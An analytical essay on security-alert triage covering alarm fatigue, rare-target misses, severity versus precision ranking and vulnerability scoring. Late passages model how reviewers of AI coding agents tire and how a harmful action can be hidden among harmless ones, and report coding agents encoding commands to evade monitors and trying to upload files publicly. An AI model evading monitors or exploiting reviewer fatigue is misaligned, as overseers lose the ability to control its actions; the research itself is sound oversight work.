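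Even a small loss of attention could matter. Suppose the company adds a rule that raises 1,000 alerts a month, each with an expected loss of $200 and a review cost of $100. If false alerts have no effect beyond the time spent reviewing them, the rule saves the company $100,000 a month. But the bulk exports and changed bank details in the three-pattern example put $9 million a month at stake. If the extra alerts led analysts to overlook another 2% of those attacks, the company would lose $180,000 a month, more than the rule saves, and should drop the rule.

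Psychologists have studied two effects that could cause such a loss. The *cry-wolf effect* is a slower or weaker response to alarms from a source that has often been wrong. The *prevalence effect* is a tendency to miss things because they are rare, whether or not there have been false alarms. "Alarm fatigue" is a looser term for responses that decline as alarms accumulate.

### Ignoring alarms that are usually false

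Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, interrupted people's work on a tracking task with warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings. People responded quickly when precision was high and usually slowly when it was low. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that most responses were quick at a precision of 39% or more, and most were slow at 25%.

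Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to optimal for the payments on offer. Their participants may have stayed just as attentive and put their effort where it earned the most.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in which 256 people ordered supplies in a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system flagged containers of product as faulty. The alarms' precision ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, 56 students had to accept or ignore each alarm without checking it. Students whose alarms were real only 10% of the time eventually acted on about 16% of them. Sixteen of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less ignored more than 90% of them.

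Others acted on some alarms and ignored the rest. Earlier experiments had found that many people respond to a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that are real. An analyst who did this with Pattern A would open 1.6% of its alerts and find a theft about once every four months.

In the second experiment, 80 other students could check an alarm before deciding, which took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. At a precision of 10%, students made the right decision on 98% of alarms. A third experiment raised the checking time to about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth experiment, however, an additional task changed how people responded.

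The checks took time from other work. At precisions of 50% or less, students who could check alarms completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 for those who couldn't. This is good evidence that a false alarm can take up time without weakening later responses, at least in short sessions with quick and reliable checks. A security analyst's checks are slower and less certain, and the analyst usually has other duties.

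The payments in the first experiment also made it sensible to ignore alarms, because participants lost as many points for a needless response as for a missed fault. A missed theft costs an analyst's employer far more than a needless check, but analysts may still ignore alerts if their manager judges them by how many cases they close.

### Roden's simulated security team

Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, tested a task closer to real security work. The analysis covers 51 people, mostly undergraduates, who reviewed 50 alerts each about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. They had to decide which alerts to escalate to a senior analyst. In one group, half the alerts were false. In the other, 96% were. (Roden calls these figures false alarm rates, but they are shares of alerts, not of harmless events.)

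The noisy group took 38% longer but escalated 98% of its real alerts, compared with 84% in the quieter group. Roden suggested that people who see many harmless events become better at noticing an unusual one. But each person in the noisy group saw only two real alerts, and Roden had designed one of them to be obvious.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) appears to reanalyse the same sessions with some alerts relabelled. The average times are identical, but the noisy group now has seven real alerts per person instead of two.

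| Labels | Share of alerts that were false | Real alerts escalated (average) | Precision of escalations (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 84% | 75% |
| Original | 96% | 98% | 17% |
| Revised | 50% | 78% | 80% |
| Revised | 86% | 69% | 42% |

With the revised labels, the noisy group's average is lower, but the difference is not statistically significant. If the sessions are the same, people in the noisy group caught the two original alerts nearly every time but the five added ones little more than half the time. The difficulty of recognising the real alerts may therefore have mattered more than the number of false ones.

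Bayes' theorem predicts that the noisy group would have much lower precision even if people's judgement stayed the same, yet both analyses count the drop as worse performance. With the original labels, the quieter group escalated 84% of real alerts and 32% of false ones. At those rates, someone with two real alerts among 50 would have a precision of about 10%, below the noisy group's 17%.

The extra time is also hard to interpret. Roden accidentally put an entire class of 20 into the quieter group, while most of the volunteers, who generally worked more slowly, were in the noisy group.

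### Missing what is rare

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for objects in images resembling X-rays of airport baggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. No detector raised false alarms in this experiment, so the increase came from the targets' rarity.

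Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added images of known cancers to the normal work of a breast screening clinic. The radiologists missed about 30% of them, more than twice the share they missed when they saw the same images in a set where cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained airport screeners also show the effect, and that drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare.

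*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found the same effect in email security. Thirty people handled 300 emails each, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy declined roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Each person in the 1% group received only three attacks, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches the baggage and cancer studies.

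People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner, or because they need stronger evidence before they report one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention.

The effect is difficult to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that improved detection mixed in short periods with many targets and gave people feedback on whether their answers were right, but it also produced more false alarms. A security team might accept that trade-off when a false alarm leads only to another check.

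Telling analysts that an attack would be severe may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger influence. A "critical" label therefore probably won't make an analyst as alert to a rare attack as to a common one.

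At a precision of 1.6%, real Pattern A alerts are almost as rare as the rarest targets in the baggage experiment. If analysts missed 30% of the thefts they reviewed, they would stop about 11 a month instead of 16. Each $100 review would still prevent an average loss of about $5,500, so Pattern A would still be worth reviewing. But the company may want to keep Pattern A's alerts in a separate queue. Of the alerts about changed bank details, 40% are real. If the company mixed the two patterns, only about 3% of the alerts in the combined queue would be real, and analysts might become less careful with both.

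### The same attacks with more noise

Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of false alerts from the effect of real ones becoming rarer. Roden kept the number of alerts at 50, so adding false alerts meant removing real ones. Manzey and colleagues lowered precision by making faults rarer. A cleaner test keeps the real attacks the same and changes only the number of irrelevant alerts.

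In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with 124 students in 63 small groups, who used a university department's monitoring system. The researchers inserted the same two simulated attacks into recorded network traffic for every group. Some groups used the default detection rules. For the others, the researchers turned off 2,753 rules that neither attack would trigger, such as those about chat software.

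One attack raised several high-priority alerts, and the extra irrelevant alerts made no significant difference to how often groups reported it. The other attack raised only one, and the odds of reporting it were about three times as high in the set-up with fewer irrelevant alerts. Irrelevant alerts can therefore reduce detection even when attacks are no rarer, especially when an attack leaves little evidence.

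But the students had only 50 minutes, so the groups with more alerts may have run out of time before they reached the important one, rather than become less attentive. The experiment was also too short to show whether months of false alerts would teach people to distrust the system. Warnings to the public provide some evidence about these longer periods.

### Tornado warnings

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 using the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings in an area that no tornado followed. After adjustment for other factors, an increase of one standard deviation in this ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. This may be a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings.

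Later surveys are less consistent. One published in 2015 found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted how residents responded to warnings, but did not predict their estimates of the ratio. A 2019 survey of the south-eastern states found that neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who perceived more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

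The studies measure different things. A survey records what people report doing, while casualties depend on what they did, where they lived and how much time they had. Areas with many false alarms may also have less sturdy housing, or storms that are harder to forecast and escape, and Simmons and Sutter could adjust only for differences they had measured.

People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. A forecaster may count a warning as false if the tornado misses the area, while a resident who saw a violent storm may think the warning was justified. A high false alarm ratio is unlikely to make residents consciously distrust warnings if they don't notice it, but repeated uneventful warnings could still change their habits.

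Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more real events. When American forecasters began issuing shorter tornado warnings in 2012, the false-alarm ratio fell, but so did the share of tornadoes they warned about. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally. They doubted that accepting more missed tornadoes to reduce false alarms, or more false alarms to improve detection, would save lives.

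Neither result transfers easily to a security team. A household may receive a few warnings a year about its own safety, while an analyst may review dozens of alerts a day about someone else's data. The tornado studies test whether people keep trusting a source over years, not whether they stay careful through a long shift.

### How much oversight a person can provide

People who supervise AI agents may face that second problem. Coding agents can run commands and delete files, and many pause for a person to approve risky actions. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a system that asks for more approvals can be less safe.

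Turan modeled a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, called the capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with every further review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, but only one in five after the 65th. Turan applied this model to 125 actions, of which 83 needed approval or blocking, and varied how many of them the system sent to the reviewer.

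| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan chose the shape and slope of the fatigue curve rather than measuring them, and says that the disadvantage of sending everything for review follows from that choice. This result describes what would happen if people tired in this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

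The result also depends on the order of review. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end would not reduce the attention the riskiest received. The reviewer would also catch some of the dangerous actions near the end, since their reliability never falls below 20%. In the model, sending everything would then never be worse than sending less. A security team can sort its alerts this way, but a coding agent often needs an answer before it can continue, so its reviewer can't always leave the safest actions until last.

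An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of approval when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review. When the system sent 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

### When an AI system reviews first

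An AI system can examine alerts first and pass on only those that seem suspicious. It doesn't get bored, and its filtering can make attacks less rare among the alerts people review.

Automated filtering can make people more or less likely to miss an attack, depending on what it removes. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which software blocks most attacks, so the remaining ones become rarer and people are more likely to miss them. An AI reviewer that closes false alerts has the opposite effect, because real attacks then make up a larger share of what analysts see.

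The main danger of an AI reviewer is that it also closes real alerts, as the language models in Canale's simulation did. At similar rates, it would close 900 of Pattern A's 1,000 false alerts and five of its 16 real ones, leaving analysts with 111 alerts, about 10% of them real. If analysts missed rare thefts as often as people missed objects in the baggage experiment, they would stop about nine thefts a month with the AI reviewer and 11 without it. The AI reviewer would improve detection only if it closed no more than two of the 16 real alerts.

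That comparison assumes the company has enough analysts to review all 1,016 alerts. If the analysts have time for only 300, they would do better with the AI reviewer, because they could read every alert it sent them.

Current models may not separate dangerous actions from safe ones well enough to do this alone. The AI scorer Turan tested caught every dangerous action only when it also sent nearly every safe one to a person. A stronger model did slightly better. But Turan labelled the 125 actions without a second person and weighted them towards difficult cases, so ordinary actions might be easier to sort.

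People may also become less careful when a first review makes alerts more reliable. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students judged 98% of alarms correctly when precision was 10%, but only 87% when it was 90%, because they accepted many alarms without checking them. These mistakes would matter little if the next step were another check, but a great deal if it were a report to the police. The students were also most willing to leave a container unchecked when the system was usually right to pass it. Analysts might similarly stop looking at alerts that an AI reviewer has closed.

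### A study that could settle the dispute

A better test could use Rosso and colleagues' method of inserting simulated attacks into a working security centre. Professional analysts would review their normal alerts for several months without knowing which attacks were simulated. Researchers would turn a noisy pattern on for some analysts and off for others, and measure how often each group recognised attacks flagged by a different, more precise pattern.

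The design would have to separate the possible causes. Every analyst would need enough time to open every alert, so that displacement could not explain any difference. The researchers would vary the number of simulated attacks separately from the number of false alerts, to distinguish the effect of rarity from that of noise. They could repeat the comparison with an AI system as the first reviewer, and also insert attacks among the alerts it closed. Turan proposes a similar step for supervising AI agents, which is to measure how real reviewers' reliability changes as requests accumulate.

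Such a study would need many simulated attacks. By the usual statistical standards, each group would need about 430 of them to distinguish a 95% chance of recognising an attack from a 90% chance. The researchers would have to insert them slowly to keep attacks rare. If 20 analysts each received one a week, each group would take about five months. The same analysts would need about two years to detect a fall from 95% to 93%, which is close to the fall that made the extra rule not worth adding at the start of this section.

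## What records of real alerts show about ranking by severity

If severe alerts were more likely to be real than mild ones, a team that ranked alerts by severity would get much of the benefit of ranking them by precision, without estimating precision. Researchers have tested this on recorded alerts and on software flaws.

### Severity as a guide to which alerts are real

In September 2026 Uetz and colleagues published a test on eight sets of alerts in which they knew which alerts came from an attack. They compared five ways of ranking alerts:

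- the severity level that the rule's author had assigned
- how many alerts the same machine raised at about the same time
- how many different rules those alerts came from
- how rare that type of alert was
- how irregularly it recurred

They then combined all five, choosing the weights for each dataset from the results on the other seven.

Ranking by severity alone had an average AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The weighted combination of methods averaged 0.92, with severity making up only about 12% of the weight. The best single method, counting the different rules triggered within an hour, averaged 0.87. Results differed widely between datasets.

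| Source of the alerts | Share of alerts that were true | AUROC of severity alone | AUROC of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEDALE testbed, computers | 3% | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| A real company's servers | 12% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AIT testbed, computers | 33% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AIT testbed, network traffic | 0.5% | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| SOCBED testbed, computers | 21% | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| SOCBED testbed, network traffic | 81% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
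| APT29 testbed, computers | 98% | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| APT29 testbed, network traffic | 31% | 0.50 | 0.73 |

On two datasets, severity separated true alerts from false ones almost perfectly and did better than the combination. It was useless or nearly so on three others, including the only dataset with harmless activity from a real company. A team can't tell which of these cases it resembles without checking its own past alerts.

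Suppose analysts have time for only a tenth of the alerts. In the DEDALE data, 51 of 1,819 alerts were true. Ranking by the combination put 50 of them in the top tenth, while ranking by severity put an average of 7.7 there. A random tenth would contain about five. In the AIT network data, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true, and the top tenth contained 43 of them when ranked by the combination and 28.6 when ranked by severity.

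These counts exaggerate the practical difference, because one attack can produce many true alerts. All 51 true alerts in the DEDALE data came from one simulated attack that lasted eight days. An analyst who recognised any of the seven or eight alerts that ranking by severity placed near the top might have uncovered the whole attack. The eight datasets contain only five simulated attacks, too few to estimate reliably how many attacks each ranking would miss.

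The test also did not measure impact. An AUROC of 0.50 means that severity ratings were no better than chance at separating real alerts from false ones, but they might still have predicted very well how much harm a real attack would do. Uetz and colleagues left out the adjustments that companies make for important machines and users, because these are subjective and easy to bias when the attack is already known. They also assumed that every alert takes the same time to review.

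The combination's advantage also depends on waiting for later alerts. If a team wants a ranking immediately, the combination can use only earlier alerts, and its average AUROC then fell to 0.75, hardly better than severity alone.

### Three attacks among 14 million alerts

Testbeds contain far more attacks than most real networks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115.6 million alerts from a working security centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's network monitoring tool generated the alerts between 2018 and 2022. The centre had nine security staff and received an average of 87,000 of these alerts a day.

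For the last 20 months of the period, the researchers worked out why the tool had raised each alert.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Harmless activity with a known explanation | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

About one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack. That rate would be much lower without one break-in, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks. The two other successful attacks in those months produced 13 alerts between them, or about one alert in 1.1 million.

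For most of the harmless alerts, the rules had correctly detected the activity they were written to detect, but the centre had a good reason for that activity. Companies hired to test the centre's defences caused 2.7 million alerts. Another 2.6 million were about failures in the logging system, and 1.4 million concerned outside organisations' websites that the centre hosted for joint projects.

Precision could be either 0.008% or more than 27%, depending on whether failed attacks count as real. A team can use either definition, but its estimate of impact must cover the same attacks. Most of the failed attacks were scans for vulnerable machines and did almost no damage. If the team counts them as real and multiplies the higher precision by the $500,000 cost of a data theft, it overestimates the expected loss at $137,000 per alert. If it counts only the three successful attacks, at $500,000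 each, the expected loss is about ten cents per alert. Reviewing every alert at $100 each would cost $1.4 billion and prevent $1.5 million of losses.

The centre did not try to review every alert. A system that automatically blocks suspicious addresses handled 45% of the alerts in this period, leaving nearly 14,000 a day.

Yang and colleagues did not test severity ratings, but the largest attack shows how little one alert can reveal. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password. The break-in itself raised no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other computers, and 1,069 of the later alerts were for attempts to log in to outside systems. One such login alert would mean little alone, but the server raised 1,100 alerts in about four hours, while the average machine raised 0.14. An analyst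 disconnected the server at 7:11.

Yang and colleagues also gave each machine a daily score that added up the rarity of every type of alert it had raised. All three attacked machines had unusually high scores. This finding may be compatible with that of Uetz and colleagues, who found that ranking alerts by rarity did no better than chance. A score that adds up different types of alert also rises with their variety, and ranking by variety was the best single method in the test by Uetz and colleagues. The result from Yang and colleagues is a promising lead at most, because it rests on only three attacks.

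Ranking alerts cannot help staff find an attack that raises no alert. The whole period covered by the alerts included 11 successful attacks, and the monitoring tool led staff to seven of them. Users or other parties discovered the remaining four, all of which involved stolen accounts. Attackers had used one of these accounts to send phishing emails and another to mine cryptocurrency.

The share of alerts that came from successful attacks could be somewhat higher than 0.01%, because the unexplained alerts may include attacks that nobody discovered. The centre also attracts more scans than a typical company would, because researchers around the world can connect directly to parts of its network. The study covers only network alerts, not those from software on individual computers.

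### Severity and probability in software flaws

Security teams face a similar choice when they decide which software flaws to fix. Companies publish tens of thousands of new flaws a year, more than anyone has time to fix, and attackers exploit only a small share of them. These decisions are a useful second test because severity and probability have separate public scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days.

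Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, borrowed a method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. They compared software flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws, and looked back at how the two groups differed. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. The existence of a published, working demonstration of an attack was much more informative, and fixing the flaws for which criminals were selling attack tools reduced the risk most.

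CVSS does slightly better in more recent figures from Empirical Security. *Introducing EPSS v4* uses "efficiency" for the share of fixes that go to exploited flaws, which corresponds to precision, and "coverage" for the share of exploited flaws that get fixed, which corresponds to the detection rate. The table gives its results for two policies with about the same coverage.

| Policy | Share of all flaws fixed | Efficiency | Coverage |
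|---|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| Fix flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | 47% | about 75% |

The CVSS policy is about 1.5 times as good as chance, since choosing half of all flaws at random would cover half of the exploited ones. The EPSS policy is about 12 times as good as chance. These figures imply that attackers exploited about 4% of the flaws. At that base rate, a CVSS score of 7 or more has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, compared with more than 20 for a score above the EPSS cut-off.

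A stricter severity threshold doesn't solve the problem. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which describes the previous version of EPSS, found that raising the CVSS threshold from 7 to 9.1 reduced coverage from 82.1% to 33.5%. Even at the higher threshold, only 6.1% of fixes went to exploited flaws. With a similar amount of work, EPSS reached 90.4% coverage, and 24.1% of fixes went to exploited flaws.

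Empirical Security, which develops EPSS, judged both EPSS and CVSS by how well they predicted exploitation, which CVSS is not meant to do. The company released a fifth version of EPSS in June 2026. Its announcement, *EPSS V5 Is Here*, reports that EPSS's score for ranking exploited flaws above others rose from 0.514 to 0.633, compared with about 0.025 for a random ranking. The announcement doesn't give coverage or efficiency for the new version, so the company's latest available figures for those are from version 4.

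#### An independent comparison

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested version 4 of EPSS against CVSS. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after it was published and used each system's scores to select 5% of the flaws. They then counted how many of the selected flaws the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in the following 180 days.

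| Flaws published in | Flaws each system chose | Later added to the catalogue | Chosen by CVSS | Chosen by EPSS | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| January–March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

EPSS clearly did better than CVSS in the first period, but the second had too few exploited flaws to show which was better. In both periods, more than half of the exploited flaws were on neither list. The lists also differed greatly. In the first period, they shared only 268 flaws, and the CVSS list included three exploited flaws that were not on the EPSS list.

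Only 0.83% of the flaws that EPSS flagged in the first period later entered CISA's catalogue, far below the 47% efficiency that Empirical Security reports. The main reason is that the base rate was lower. Empirical Security counted any sign of exploitation, and about 4% of all published flaws met that standard, while only 0.1% of the new flaws in this test entered CISA's much shorter catalogue. The likelihood ratio for EPSS fell much less, from more than 20 in Empirical Security's data to about 8 in this test. The ratio for CVSS was about 2.5, so severity also helped somewhat.

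Martinuz and Ceravolo also showed that ranking by severity leaves much of the order undecided when many items have the same score. In 2025, 3,743 flaws had a CVSS score of exactly 9.8, but the list had only 1,678 places for them. The researchers filled these places by publication date, so severity alone determined only about an eighth of the list. The list included five exploited flaws. With other ways of breaking the tie, it could have included as few as three or as many as nine, compared with 16 on the EPSS list. A security team with 50 rules labelled "critical" has the same problem, and whatever order its software uses will determine most of what the analysts read.

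#### Multiplying the two scores

These comparisons set severity against probability, and neither tests the product of the two. Multiplying CVSS by EPSS would not give an expected loss, because CVSS scores aren't proportional to losses. They also already reflect how easy a flaw is to exploit, so the product would partly count probability twice.

EPSS scores also need adjusting. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compared several scores for 113 flaws and found that they are not interchangeable measures of risk. The median EPSS score was only 0.03 over 30 days, but the probabilities were considerably higher over a year. A company that will leave a flaw unfixed for a year should use the longer period. It also needs to know whether it uses the affected software and what an attacker could reach through it, because EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation anywhere in the world.

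### OpenAI's alerts about its own coding agents

AI developers now produce such records too. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Another AI model reads what each agent saw, its reasoning and its actions, and rates how serious any misbehaviour would be. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. In tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest.

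OpenAI found agents misbehaving in ways such as encoding commands to get them past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. It had not found any sabotage or scheming. No alerts reached the highest severity level, so people who reviewed only that level would have seen none of this misbehaviour.

OpenAI's monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, so even if every alert was false, the false-positive rate would be at most 0.01%, a tenth of Pattern A's. But OpenAI did not report how many of the 1,000 alerts were real, so their precision could be 1% or 90%. Precision hardly affects whether to review them, since 1,000 reviews at $100 each would cost only $100,000. It would matter a great deal if OpenAI wanted the monitor to stop agents automatically.

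The absence of alerts at the highest level is also hard to interpret, because the monitor may have missed something that serious or there may have been nothing to find. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, which is some evidence of a good detection rate. But employees are more likely to notice clumsy misbehaviour than an agent that hides what it is doing. Planting known examples of concealed misbehaviour among ordinary sessions would be a better test.

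### Measuring the losses prevented

None of these studies measures whether ranking by precision times impact prevents more loss than ranking by severity alone. Uetz and colleagues count true alerts, and the studies of software flaws count exploited flaws. A method could score higher on both counts and still allow greater losses if the few attacks it missed were the most expensive. Lee and colleagues added up costs in their test of intrusion detection, but they assigned those costs themselves, used a simulated network, and did not rank alerts by precision times impact.

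The most direct test would be an experiment in which some companies ranked alerts by severity and others by the product. It would need a lot of data. In the three-pattern example, ranking by the product covers about $600,000 more expected loss a month than ranking by severity. But each theft costs $500,000 and the number that analysts find varies by chance, so the monthly totals vary by about $1 million. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 47 months of data for each policy. If thefts still cost $500,000 on average but the largest loss was a hundred times the smallest, they would need about 330 months. The Illinois centre had 11 successful attacks in about four years, so many organisations would have to pool their data.

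Researchers could learn faster by applying both rankings to the same recorded alerts. In the example, both rankings include the same 250 alerts from Pattern A and differ only in the other 50, so comparing them on the same records removes most of the variation due to chance. Roughly five months of records might then be enough if every theft cost the same, or about 30 months if costs varied as widely as before. This design would show which attacks analysts would have seen under each ranking, but not whether they would have recognised those attacks.

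The records would need to contain several things that organisations rarely keep together:

- **Scores from before the outcome.** Severity and estimated precision must be the values the team had when the alert arrived. Martinuz and Ceravolo had to reconstruct old scores from archives because both CVSS and EPSS scores change after publication.
- **Verdicts on unread alerts.** Analysts would have to investigate a random sample of the alerts they normally leave unread.
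- **The loss without a response.** When an analyst stops an attack, the loss it would have caused has to be estimated, preferably by someone who doesn't know how either method ranked the alert.
- **Time.** The team needs to record how long each review took and how quickly the damage occurred.
- **Attacks without alerts.** These don't affect the choice between two rankings of the same alerts, but they do affect whether the company should spend its money on better rankings or better detectors.

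The Illinois records show that comparing the two policies would be difficult even for a well-organised centre. Its staff took an average of 53 days to investigate an attack. The alerts for two of the 11 attacks were missing from the logs, and the centre deleted its detailed connection records after two years because they took up too much space. Its incident reports included the consequences of 89% of attacks, but Yang and colleagues could classify these only by type, such as stolen passwords or a compromised server. Someone would also have to put a cost on each consequence.
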